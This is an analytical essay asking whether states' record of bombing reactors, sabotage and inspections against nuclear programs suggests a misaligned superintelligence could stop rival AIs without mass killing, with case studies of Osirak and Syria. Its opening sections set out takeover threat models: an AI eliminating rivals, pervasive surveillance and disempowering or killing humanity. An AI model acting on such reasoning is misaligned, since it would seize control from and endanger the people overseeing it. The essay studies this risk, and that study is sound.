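# Strikes, sabotage and inspections against weapons programs as a precedent for an AI preventing rival AIs

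## The question and the argument to be tested

Since the 1940s, states have repeatedly tried to stop rivals from building nuclear weapons by bombing reactors, sabotaging equipment, killing scientists and sending in inspectors. They have almost never set out to kill the rival country's population. This record bears on a dispute about artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers expect that an AI far more capable than people, with goals of its own, would kill humanity, partly because people could build a second such AI to compete with it. If states can deal with a rival's weapons program without mass killing, perhaps an AI could deal with its rivals in the same way.

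In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, responds to readers who supposed that an AI with no interest in people would leave them alone. He gives two reasons to doubt this. First, the AI could put the energy in the biosphere and the sun to other uses, and people would not survive the loss of either. Second, a humanity that has just produced one superintelligence "has the potential to cough up another superintelligence, if left unchecked", and the new one could be a problem for the first AI even if unaided humans could not.

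Soares thinks that, for an AI, taking humanity apart would probably be easier than building infrastructure robust to whatever superintelligence people produced next. A footnote describes the alternative as monitoring so pervasive that it catches and shuts down every attempt to build a competitor, even while the people being monitored do their best to subvert it. "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" Soares asks. States that oppose a nuclear program face a roughly similar task, also against clever antagonists. Soares's argument assumes that the AI is truly indifferent to people, and commenters on the post, including Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman, disputed how much such an AI would save by killing anyone.

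### Misalignment and the motive to prevent rivals

MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) defines artificial superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. Aligning such a system means making it robustly pursue the objectives its developers intend. A misaligned superintelligence pursues something else, possibly without malice or any malfunction its developers would notice. MIRI attributes the danger to how developers make modern AI. They train a network until its behavior scores well rather than writing goals into it, so it may end up pursuing something that only resembles what they rewarded. MIRI compares this to evolution. Natural selection favored humans who passed on their genes, and humans came to want, among other things, sweet and fatty food, which was a fair guide to good nutrition until people invented junk food.

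Nobody can say in advance what goal a misaligned system would have, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some of its conduct is predictable. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) defends two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a superintelligence might care only about calculating the decimals of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis is that certain intermediate aims help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to adopt them. Bostrom discusses five such aims: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, thinking better, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. Preventing rivals follows from these aims, though Bostrom does not list it. He concludes that the pi calculator would in many situations have a reason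 to eliminate potential threats to itself and its goals, and adds in a footnote that human beings might be such threats.

Suppose that the pi calculator shares the world with a second superintelligence that makes paperclips. Matter and energy used for paperclips cannot be used to compute pi, and the paperclip maker may be strong enough to rewrite or destroy the pi calculator. The same holds for any other goal that more resources would always serve. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), makes this argument and adds that the first superintelligence may have to act before it is fully ready, because it does not control when people finish the second. A group of superintelligences that had agreed to divide the available resources would have the same motive to keep newcomers out.

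The argument so far is more about the AI's aim than its means. Bostrom warns that convergent reasons don't make an agent's specific actions easy to predict, and that the situation becomes complicated, in ways nobody yet fully understands, when the agent is unsure whether other powerful superintelligences exist. Yudkowsky and Soares describe two ways an AI could deal with competition. It could permanently remove humanity's ability to create competing AIs, or it could become so strong that no later superintelligence could even slightly inconvenience it, though they note that this may be impossible if defending against some attacks always takes a lot of resources. Taken literally, neither requires anyone to die, since people can lose an ability and live. MIRI also states its claim conditionally, saying that if a superintelligence had an easy way to eliminate all rivals and never have to worry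 about them again, it would be likely to take it.

### The precedent argument

The record of states' strikes, sabotage and inspections against weapons programs suggests that an AI might have an easy way to prevent rival AIs without killing people on a large scale. This inference has four premises.

1. States have stopped weapons programs without mass killing.
2. What made that possible also holds for AI development.
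3. A superintelligence would be at least as able as states.
4. A superintelligence would choose the less lethal means where these suffice.

The argument's conclusion is that a misaligned superintelligence could and would stop rival AIs without mass killing. A rival AI here means any other AI, built by humans or by other AIs, that is strong enough to threaten the superintelligence's goals.

The claim that an AI could stop its rivals needs different support from the claim that it would, and premises 1 to 3 together concern whether it could. The evidence for premise 1 is what happened to particular programs after somebody intervened. Much depends on whether "stopped" means permanent prevention, where the program never reaches its goal, or only delay, where it takes longer than it would have without the intervention. Premise 2 needs a technical comparison. Nuclear programs have choke points,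 which are inputs or facilities that a program needs and cannot quickly replace, and AI development may or may not have equivalents. Premise 3 is open to doubt even if a superintelligence by definition outdoes humans at everything, because states also command armies, territory and legal authority, and an AI might start with none of these.

The claim about what an AI would do rests on premise 4. That premise depends on why states held back from mass killing, so a count of programs stopped does not support it. If states held back because mass killing takes a lot of resources or invites retaliation, an AI in a similar position would have a similar reason. If they held back out of moral revulsion, or because their own citizens would not have tolerated it, a system indifferent to people would not share that reason. Premise 4 also depends on the evidence on premise 1, because it applies only "where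 these suffice". A ten-year delay may suffice for a government that hopes the hostile regime will have fallen or signed a treaty by then, but it may not suffice for an AI that wants to be rid of competitors permanently.

Soares's claim is comparative, so showing that gentler methods are feasible would not refute it. A critic must also show that they take little effort, or that the AI would have some reason to make the extra effort. If the precedent argument fails, that would not prove that the AI would kill everyone, because a superintelligence may have methods that no state ever had and could stop rivals harmlessly even if premise 2 is false. If the argument succeeds, people would still not necessarily be safe, because it addresses only one motive for killing them. Soares regards everyone's death as overdetermined, with the AI's demand for resources sufficient by itself, and MIRI adds that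 waste and heat from an AI's fast-growing industry could make the Earth uninhabitable without any intention to kill.

### What counterproliferation covers

Premise 1 describes counterproliferation, which here means using force, sabotage, killing, pressure or inspection to stop or set back another party's acquisition of a weapon. Official usage is less settled. Fischer's *Counterproliferation* (2014), a guide for students of intelligence, calls it "a nebulous term" and compares several definitions. The Oxford Dictionary confines it to nuclear weapons, the US National Counterproliferation Center applies it to all weapons of mass destruction, and the FBI extends it to some technology unrelated to such weapons. The tools Fischer surveys are mostly undramatic: prosecutions, sanctions, export controls, inspections and the interception of cargo. In one interception, American and British agents seized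 a German-flagged ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya.

The military sense of "counterproliferation" owes much to a speech of 7 December 1993, in which the US defense secretary, Les Aspin, launched the Defense Counterproliferation Initiative. Earlier nonproliferation policy had relied on persuading states not to seek the bomb and on denying materials and know-how to those that did. In remarks reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Counterproliferation Initiative*, Aspin argued that denial would no longer be enough, and he added protection to prevention as a task. The 1991 Gulf War had revealed an Iraqi nuclear program much more extensive than Washington had known about, and Aspin wanted better intelligence, missile defenses and non-nuclear munitions that could reach underground installations. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Radical Responses to Radical Regimes*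 (1995) describes the new capabilities as intended primarily for reaction, but also for preemptive use when no other option offered a better defense. Diplomacy, treaties and export controls remained the primary means of preventing proliferation.

"Preemptive" properly suggests that the enemy is about to attack. The best-known raids on nuclear facilities came much earlier than that. They were preventive strikes, meant to stop a capability from becoming an imminent threat.

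### How a state makes a bomb

Those raids concentrated on a few kinds of facility because of the physics of nuclear weapons. In *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), a study for the US Congress, the Office of Technology Assessment divided making nuclear weapons into three stages: producing the nuclear material, building a weapon around it, and fitting the weapon to a delivery system such as an aircraft or missile. It judged the first stage the most difficult. A bomb needs fissile material, in practice highly enriched uranium or plutonium. When neutrons strike the atoms of this material, the atoms split and release more neutrons, which split more atoms in a chain reaction.

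The uranium route begins with ore, in which about 99.3 percent of the uranium is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction, and 0.7 percent is uranium-235, which can. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. It is hard because the two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to exploit the small difference in their weight. Most modern plants do this with gas centrifuges, as the US Department of Energy's *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025) describes. Operators turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feed it into fast-spinning cylinders. The heavier uranium-238 moves toward the outer edge, and the machine produces two streams, one slightly richer in uranium-235 and one slightly poorer. Because a single pass raises the share only slightly, engineers connect many centrifuges into a cascade, in which each stage enriches the product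 of the one before.

Fuel for most power reactors contains 3 to 5 percent uranium-235. Uranium at 20 percent or more counts as highly enriched, and weapons-grade uranium is typically 90 percent or more. Measured by the atoms that must be removed, however, reactor fuel is already most of the way to weapons grade. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. A plant that lost none of those 7 would have to remove about 825 of the 993 heavier atoms to reach 4 percent, and only about 167 more to reach 90 percent. This is why the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons?* describes the later steps as easier and quicker than the first, and why a civilian enrichment plant worries a country's neighbors. Analysts express this worry as breakout time, the time a state would need to make enough bomb-grade material for one weapon. It doesn't include the further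 work of building the weapon.

A state that wants plutonium for weapons has to make it in a reactor, because plutonium hardly occurs in nature. When uranium-238 in the reactor absorbs a neutron, it turns into plutonium-239 after radioactive decay. Workers then remove the irradiated fuel and chemically separate the plutonium, a step known as reprocessing. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) explains that this is easier than enrichment because plutonium and uranium are different elements, although the spent fuel is so radioactive that the work requires heavy shielding and remote handling. Short irradiation yields the purest plutonium-239, and some reactor designs are better suited to producing it, particularly those that use graphite or heavy water to slow the neutrons. A state can make plutonium this way without enriched uranium, but it needs a reactor, which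 is a large, expensive facility at a single site.

Designing a simple bomb is a modest obstacle compared with obtaining fissile material. The Carnegie Endowment (2001) judged that most states could design an early-generation weapon, and noted that American college students had produced plausible designs from unclassified information. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, a competent designer can be confident without a nuclear test that a relatively unsophisticated weapon will work, and does not need an advanced computer. Outsiders have therefore concentrated on fissile material as the choke point. Its production is also the most visible part of the work, short of a test explosion. The Office of Technology Assessment thought, though, that in many cases a government's ability to manage a long, complex project and keep it secret might matter more than technical hurdles.

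The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, monitors this material. *Treaty Verification*, a tutorial from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes the agency as an autonomous organization within the United Nations system. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires members without nuclear weapons to place all their nuclear material under safeguards, which are the accounting, cameras and inspections the agency uses to check that nobody has diverted it from peaceful use. The agency's benchmark, a "significant quantity", is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The IAEA reports that its inspectors made more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites in 2024.

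The IAEA says its safeguards are meant to deter the spread of nuclear weapons by detecting misuse early. The agency cannot physically prevent misuse, and its access depends on agreements with the states it inspects. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment considered secret production outside declared sites a greater danger than diversion from them. Early that year the IAEA made its first request for a special inspection, in North Korea. North Korea refused, and the agency referred the matter to the UN Security Council. Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have since signed an Additional Protocol, under which inspectors also look for undeclared activities. A member can still accumulate weapons material under safeguards, withdraw from the treaty and claim that the safeguards no longer apply.

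## What counts as stopping a program, and how often it has happened

Premise 1 of the precedent argument is that states have stopped weapons programs without mass killing. A government that has bombed a reactor can claim to have stopped a program after almost any result, even if the bomb is only delayed by three years or the program continues in a tunnel. These results have to be separated before successes can be counted.

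### Five outcomes of an intervention

An intervention can delay a weapons program, prevent it permanently, lead the state's leaders to abandon it, displace it or accelerate it. A program may end permanently because the state loses the means to continue or because its leaders give up.

Abandonment by choice means giving up a weapons program while still able to continue it. *The Right Tool for the Job* (Petrovics, 2021), a study of how governments with weapons programs respond to outside pressure and inducements, cites South Africa, which agreed to dismantle its program in 1989, and Brazil, which did so in 1990. Outsiders can push a government toward this decision without attacking anything. RAND's *Raising Costs to Nuclear Proliferators* (2025) describes how the United States used its leverage over security in the 1970s to press South Korea not to buy a French reprocessing plant and Taiwan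 to shut down a heavy-water reactor. Abandonment counts as permanent prevention if it lasts, but governments can change their minds. Iran cut back its program in 2003 while negotiating with Britain, France and Germany, and revived it in 2005 when the talks broke down.

Displacement means that the program continues in a hidden place or by a different technical route. A state that loses a reactor may stop pursuing plutonium and build centrifuges underground. The move takes time, so displacement often causes some delay, but it also leaves outsiders knowing less about the program. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer of the Norwegian Defence University College warned in International Security's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011) that an attack can drive a program underground while giving the outside world a false sense of security.

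Acceleration means that a country gets the bomb sooner than it would have without the intervention, or gets one it would otherwise never have built. This can happen even if the attack destroys every target. Leaders who had been undecided about a bomb may conclude that only a bomb will deter the next attack, and commit far more money and people to getting one. A single raid can set back one facility, send the work elsewhere and harden the government's resolve, so its net effect could be either to delay or to hasten the first bomb.

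All five outcomes depend on what would have happened without the intervention, so the same events, seen from outside, can fit different outcomes. Suppose a state's neighbor bombs its reactor in year 6, and the state builds a bomb in year 13. If the state would otherwise have had a bomb in year 10, the raid delayed it by three years, though the neighbor may point to the seven years between the raid and the bomb. If the program was in worse shape than outsiders knew and would not have finished until year 15, the raid accelerated it by two years. And if a new government would have canceled the program in year 8, the raid caused a bomb that would otherwise never have existed.

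The same difficulty arises when a state never builds a bomb. The raid prevented a bomb only if the state would otherwise have built one, and it caused the leaders to give up or hide their work only if they would not have done so anyway. The date of the assessment also matters. Someone assessing the invented state in year 12 would see no bomb and could not tell whether the raid had delayed one or prevented it permanently. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, analysts disagreed over whether the strikes had delayed the program by months or dismantled it for years, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Disruption or Dismantlement*.

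### How often states have attacked

The American political scientists Fuhrmann and Kreps began a systematic count after Israel bombed a reactor in Syria in 2007. Their paper, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2009), gathered the known cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear infrastructure of a state without nuclear weapons. They counted a case as serious consideration if a leader or cabinet-level official authorized an attack that did not go ahead, asked another government to cooperate in one, or argued for one in private deliberations.

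Completed attacks are uncommon. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen since 1941. The Allies attacked heavy-water production in German-occupied Norway. Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors during their 1980–1988 war. The United States struck Iraqi facilities in 1991, 1993 and, with Britain, 1998. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. Fuhrmann describes the violence caused by attacks outside ongoing wars as relatively minimal, which supports the "without mass killing" part of premise 1.

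Governments considered many other attacks that they did not carry out. In 1967 Egypt planned to destroy Dimona, Israel's main nuclear facility. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help attack a South African plant, but the United States did not agree. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India called it off at the last minute. Pakistani officials considered attacking Indian installations in 1984, and the United States and South Korea both considered bombing North Korea in the early 1990s. Not every plan was as restrained as the attacks that took place. President Kennedy's options for delaying China's program included Taiwanese saboteurs and tactical nuclear weapons.

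In Fuhrmann and Kreps's analysis, the main predictor of an attack is how threatening the program looks to the attacker. An attack is much more likely if the two states have a history of violent conflict, or if the target has an authoritarian government, which other states expect to behave more aggressively once it has the bomb. Fuhrmann points out that every strike on a state without nuclear weapons hit a non-democracy, although democracies including Australia, Britain, France and India also considered or built a bomb. The prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers in the way earlier scholars had supposed. In the journal version, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) estimated the effect of violent conflict at 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. Fox and colleagues reran the original code on the original data in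 2020 and got the same figure, which confirms the calculation but not the judgments about which events to include.

The number of cases depends heavily on the definition. Braut-Hegghammer accepts arguably only three "discriminate" attacks (Norway, Iraq in 1981 and Syria), meaning ones aimed specifically at nuclear infrastructure and not part of a wider bombing campaign. Horschig's *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation* identifies 70 known operations between 1940 and 2023, including sabotage, cyberattacks and assassinations. Some targeted states that already have nuclear weapons, such as Russian hackers' operations against American national laboratories in 2022. Fifteen took place in the early 2020s, more than in the whole of the 1980s. Horschig sees a slight upward trend but no major expansion, and notes that the total falls considerably without the operations that observers attribute to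 Israel. Successful covert operations may stay secret for decades, so the count is probably less complete for earlier years.

### Whether the attacks worked

In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Kreps and Fuhrmann examined whether 16 attacks on nuclear facilities from 1942 to 2007 delayed the target states' ability to build a bomb. They found evidence that the peacetime attacks caused modest delays and that the wartime attacks were less successful. They concluded that strikes were more effective than skeptics suggested but less effective than advocates claimed.

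An attack causes delay directly when it destroys something the program has to replace before it can continue. This works best against a choke point. Iraq and Syria had each concentrated their work in one main facility, so Israel had to destroy only one building complex in each country. A larger program has more targets. Before the 2025 strikes, Fuhrmann listed six Iranian sites that an attacker would probably have to destroy to curtail the program significantly. Losing even an important facility causes no delay if another part of the work, such as the weapon design, would have taken longer than rebuilding the facility.

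Indirect effects come from how other people react. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, write that a strike can stigmatize a program and make foreign suppliers less willing to help it. France, which had been a critical supplier to Iraq, refused to aid its nuclear program after the 1981 raid. This helps the attacker less when the target state can manage without foreign help. Fuhrmann and Kreps thought that Iran, unlike its Arab neighbors, had enough skilled people to rebuild destroyed facilities fairly quickly. Indirect effects can also work against the attacker, for example if a raid persuades the target's leaders that they need a deterrent.

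Wartime attacks achieved less, even though states at war use more force and worry less about provoking the enemy. Kreps and Fuhrmann attribute the poor results to operational failures and limited intelligence about where the critical targets were. In the 1991 Gulf War the United States bombed numerous Iraqi nuclear sites, but many of its bombs, most of them unguided, missed. Some facilities escaped because American planners did not know they existed or where they were. Preventing the enemy from getting nuclear weapons was also not always the main purpose. Iraq's raids on the Iranian power plant at Bushehr were part of a broader campaign against economic and industrial targets.

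Kreps and Fuhrmann also found that the attacks that delayed a program came well before a nuclear threat was imminent. They call this a paradox, because a strike has the least support in international law at that stage. Early strikes are also the hardest to assess, because the further a program is from a bomb, the less anyone knows about whether and when it would have produced one.

Braut-Hegghammer proposes, as a plausible hypothesis, that the effect of an attack depends on how far the nuclear program has advanced. A state with little nuclear infrastructure may give up because starting again would take too many resources and suppliers would be hard to find. A state partway to producing its own fissile material might give up or press on. Continuing would take more resources than before, and the state may fear another attack, but it also has a new reason to want a deterrent. A state that has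 already mastered the whole process can rebuild quickly, and its scientists and officials have careers invested in the program, so an attack may well speed it up. The state's wider security situation also affects the result.

Petrovics's data provide a broader but cruder test of whether force backfires. They are yearly data on states with active weapons programs from 1945 to 2012, and they show whether each state expanded or reduced its enrichment and reprocessing facilities in the year after outsiders applied some policy. States targeted in a militarized dispute, which can be anything from a threat of force to war, expanded their facilities in 16.15 percent of cases, compared with 10.48 percent for other states. They also reduced them more often, in 8.64 percent of cases compared with 6.45 percent. When Petrovics controls for other policies and for the period, disputes multiply the odds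 of a reduction by about 2.8 and the odds of an expansion by about 1.9. She concludes that coercion is risky and often counterproductive, but her figures better support her other description of the effects of force, as "highly volatile".

The comparison is limited evidence about strikes because most of the disputes had nothing to do with nuclear sites, and the measure leaves out reactors, the targets in both Iraq in 1981 and Syria. Bombing an enrichment plant could itself count as a reduction, even if the owner began rebuilding the next day. Expansion followed explicit military threats in 23 percent of cases, but that figure is based on only 26 observations. Nuclear cooperation agreements have a better record in the same data. States that had one reduced their facilities in 12.22 percent of cases, against 5.06 percent for states without one, and expanded them only slightly more often.

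Horschig draws a conclusion close to Kreps and Fuhrmann's from the research on the wider set of operations. Cyberattacks and assassinations may delay a program but rarely halt it, and operations work best when they take place well before the program is close to producing a bomb. In 2026, after further fighting with Iran, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Better-Than-Nothing Deals* listed as its first lesson for negotiators that military strikes are not decisive.

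### What so few cases can support

The record is small considering how much governments have relied on it. The Wilson Center's *Iran's Nuclear Challenge and the Military Option* calls the cases "strikingly few" even when it includes attacks that governments only considered. Fuhrmann and Kreps count only two peacetime strikes between 1941 and early 2012, Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria. They evidently class the American missile strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998 as wartime cases, though no full-scale war was under way. Even if both Israeli raids succeeded, two successes cannot rule out a success rate as low as 22 percent, because a method with that rate would still succeed twice in a row about one time in twenty.

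The wartime attacks are more numerous but not independent. The Allies repeatedly attacked the same Norwegian plant, and Iraq repeatedly attacked the same Iranian one. In Fuhrmann's survey, all the completed attacks on states without nuclear weapons targeted the programs of four countries: Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria.

None of those four had built a bomb by 2007, when Kreps and Fuhrmann's data end. Fuhrmann also names six countries that did not yet have a nuclear arsenal when other governments seriously considered attacking their programs but did not: China, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa. All six later acquired nuclear weapons. Taken at face value, these cases make attacks look completely effective.

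The comparison is misleading because governments did not choose their targets at random. American officials did not attack the Chinese and North Korean programs partly because they thought the military consequences would be too severe, and India feared condemnation if it bombed Kahuta. If attackers pick programs they expect to be able to hit, the results overstate what the same attack would achieve against an average program. Losing major wars also did far more to end the German and Iraqi programs than any single raid. Many programs end without an attack. Petrovics counts more than thirty states that have pursued nuclear weapons since 1945, of which only nine have an arsenal today.

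There is also a bias in the other direction. States attack the rivals they fear most, which tend to be governments with strong reasons to want a bomb, and such governments are harder to stop than average. It is unclear which bias is larger. Fuhrmann cautions that many of the practical considerations, such as the attacker's strength and the likely downsides of an attack, were statistically insignificant in his analysis with Kreps. The evidence that attackers choose easy targets comes mostly from what officials said and did in particular cases.

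Some of the facilities may not have been part of a serious weapons effort. West German companies were helping to build Bushehr to produce electricity. The Iraqi reactor that Israel destroyed was under IAEA safeguards, and experts still dispute what Iraq could have done with it. If a program was never going to produce a bomb, the fact that it didn't produce one after an attack is no evidence that the attack worked. A list of attacks also leaves out some successes, such as when a government sees its neighbor's reactor destroyed and decides never to start a program.

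### Stopping every attempt

Permanently preventing every rival is much harder than delaying one, because prevention fails if even one rival succeeds. If an intervention makes each attempt fail with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then the probability that all *n* attempts fail is *p*^*n*. For example, a method that stops each attempt with probability 0.9 has a 0.9^10, or about 0.35, probability of stopping all of ten attempts.

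| Chance that each attempt fails | Chance that all 10 attempts fail | Chance that all 100 attempts fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.99 |

To be 99 percent safe over 100 attempts, a defender therefore needs a success rate of about 0.9999 on each one. No historical record could establish such a rate, because showing it with 95 percent confidence would take roughly 30,000 successes in a row. If the success rate stays fixed below 1 and attempts continue, the chance of a perfect record shrinks toward zero. Permanent prevention therefore requires that the attempts stop or that the defender keeps improving. For example, if the chance of a miss starts at 10 percent and halves with every attempt, the chance of never missing is about 0.81, even over unlimited attempts.

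Real attempts are not independent. Suppose a defender has a 90 percent chance of having a surveillance method that catches everyone and a 10 percent chance of having a flawed one that lets everyone through. Each attempt still fails with probability 0.9, but the chance that all ten fail is also 0.9, instead of the 0.35 it would be if the attempts were independent. This correlation makes a perfect record more likely, but it also makes the alternative worse, since a defender with the flawed method faces ten rivals and not just one. Misses can also be linked over time, because once one program finds a way to hide from satellites or bombs, later ones can copy it, which lowers *p*. Fuhrmann and Kreps thought that Iran had probably learned from the raids on Iraq and Syria to disperse its facilities. If *p* starts at 0.9 and drops by 0.05 with each attempt, the chance of stopping five in a row is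 about 0.32, compared with 0.59 if it stays at 0.9.

Deterrence affects how many attempts a defender has to stop. Suppose each attempt fails with probability *p*, and after each failure somebody tries again with probability *q*. Let *S* be the chance that every attempt fails. The first attempt must fail, and then either nobody tries again or all the later attempts fail too, so *S* = *p*(1 − *q*) + *pqS*, which gives *S* = *p*(1 − *q*)/(1 − *pq*). If *p* is 0.9, *S* is about 0.82 when the chance of another attempt is 50%, and about 0.47 when it is 90%. A defender who cannot make each intervention much more reliable may therefore gain more from discouraging the next attempt.

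Whether attacks on nuclear programs discourage later attempts is uncertain. RAND suggests that other would-be nuclear states may be more deterred after the strikes on Iran. According to Horschig, economic sanctions have deterred states from starting weapons programs but have not worked against programs already under way. Petrovics, however, cites earlier statistical studies that found states facing military threats more likely to start a weapons program and to carry it through to a nuclear test. An attacked country may also react differently from the countries watching, so the same raid could lower *q* for most potential rivals but raise it for the most determined one.

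## Bombing a reactor: Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007

Israel destroyed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, each before it began operating. Neither country ever replaced its reactor, and Syria is not known to have tried. But the reactor was not a choke point for Iraq's program. Iraq spent the following decade secretly trying to enrich uranium, and by 1990 it was closer to a bomb than it had been on the day of the raid.

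### Osirak and the raid of 7 June 1981

Iraq signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and began to consider a bomb as early as 1971, because it feared an Israeli one. According to *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (Reiter 2005), Iraq asked France around the end of 1974 for a gas-graphite reactor, which could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France declined, and in 1975 agreed to supply a research reactor of its Osiris type and a smaller reactor. The French called the installation Osirak, and the Iraqis called it Tammuz. The larger reactor's core was to sit in a pool of ordinary water, a design that leaves few spare neutrons to turn uranium-238 into plutonium.

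Saddam Hussein, then vice president, nevertheless announced in September 1975 that the purchase was the first real step toward an Arab atomic weapon. Israel first tried to stop the project by other means. It formally raised its concerns with France in 1977, and Ford's *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* (2004), a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, describes diplomatic pressure meant to delay the program while Israeli planners prepared a strike. Israeli agents filed a false laser patent to mislead Arab researchers. In April 1979 they set off explosions at a French plant, damaging the two reactor cores intended for Iraq. They may also have killed an Egyptian nuclear engineer in Paris and two Iraqi engineers.

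France went ahead with the deliveries anyway, and in 1980 it shipped about 12 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium fuel, enriched to 93 percent. The encyclopedia article *Operation Opera* describes this as the first of six planned shipments totaling 72 kilograms, under a contract that reportedly allowed no more than 24 kilograms in Iraq at any time. That limit is just below the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kilograms. Iranian aircraft bombed the site in 1980, early in the Iran–Iraq War, with much less effect than Israel had the next year.

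On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the larger reactor in less than two minutes. No Israelis died, and the strike is usually reported to have killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French technician. The UN Security Council strongly condemned the attack in Resolution 487, calling it a "clear violation" of the UN Charter, but imposed no sanctions. The National Interest's *In 1981, Israel's Deadly Air Force Took out Saddam Hussein's Only Nuclear Reactor* notes that the condemnation had little long-term effect and that foreign opinion of the raid improved after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. Dick Cheney, the US defense secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, thanked the pilots for making that war easier.

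Few uses of force fit the phrase "without mass killing" better than this one. Whether it stopped anything is much less clear.

### What the reactor could have produced

Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, claimed in 2002 that the raid had delayed Iraq's program by as many as 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, who had served on the US National Security Council, defended the raid more carefully. He accepted that it only set the program back, but argued that the setback left Saddam without a bomb when the Gulf War began, and that sanctions and inspections after the war kept him from getting one. On Pollack's account, the delay became permanent because Saddam invaded Kuwait, which nobody in Israel could have counted on in 1981.

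All of this assumes that Osirak would have given Iraq a bomb. Estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have made differ by a factor of 25. The table lists five estimates that Reiter reports and compares them with the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kilograms.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to reach 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1983 | 1 kg | 8 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 4 years |
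| France | 4 kg | 2 years |
| Israel | 8 kg | 1 year |
| Jeremy Tamsett, 2004 | 25 kg | about 4 months |

Tamsett, whose article Reiter considers the best defense of the raid, gives a far higher estimate than anyone else. The Congressional Research Service was more skeptical than the CIA and thought that producing enough material for one warhead would most likely take 10 to 30 years. The Iraqi estimate probably deserves particular weight because the people who made it knew the project and had every reason to hope for a high number.

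Iraq would also have had to produce the plutonium without being noticed. Making enough for one bomb would have meant moving highly radioactive uranium rods in or out of the pool some 1,200 times. Each rod was about a meter long and weighed up to 20 kilograms. It would also have used more fuel than research needed, and France supplied the fuel. French technicians were at the reactor continuously and filed daily reports. Reiter concludes that they or the IAEA's inspectors would probably have caught any diversion, and France could then have ended it by withholding fuel. France also wanted to switch Iraq to a new fuel called Caramel. This fuel was enriched to only about 7 percent, could not itself have been used in a bomb, and was less suitable for making plutonium.

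Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, told a committee of the US Congress soon after the raid that inspections would have failed. Other critics pointed out that inspectors were to come at most once every two weeks, that Iraq had already shut them out for a few months in 1980 after the Iranian bombing, and that the wartime blackout it imposed in January 1981 would have made cameras useless. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed on during the 1980 closure and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. His argument is weaker for the years after 1989, because Iraq had agreed to admit the French technicians only until then. Outsiders would then have had to rely on periodic inspections, cameras and France's control of the fuel.

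In *The Osirak fallacy*, Betts (2006) raises the separate objection that destroying the reactor was practically superfluous, because Iraq had made no move to build a plant that could separate plutonium from the spent fuel on a significant scale. This goes too far, because Iraq had Italian-supplied "hot cells", shielded rooms in which technicians could have separated small amounts, and a state can build a larger plant while its first fuel is still in the reactor.

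In her policy brief for International Security on attacks on nuclear infrastructure, Braut-Hegghammer gives a different account of Osirak's purpose. She says Iraq wanted to use the reactor to develop the skills it would need if it later acquired a more suitable reactor without safeguards. It did not intend to make plutonium for bombs at Osirak. If so, Israel deprived Iraq of a place to train, a loss that none of the estimates in kilograms measures.

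### Iraq's program after the raid

The raid changed what Saddam wanted, however much plutonium it denied Iraq. Jafar Dhia Jafar, the country's leading nuclear physicist, had been in prison since 1979 on suspicion of collaborating with the opposition. Saddam brought him back in September 1981, three months after the raid, and told him that Iraq could not hold off Israeli aggression without a deterrent, and Jafar eventually ran the program.

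Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used Iraqi sources unavailable to earlier writers and concluded that the attack triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed before. The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War* summarizes her account of the earlier effort, which she calls "both directionless and disorganized". Saddam had not secured a budget or a basic organization for it and gave it only intermittent attention. The raid gave the scientists and officials who favored a bomb a chance to persuade him.

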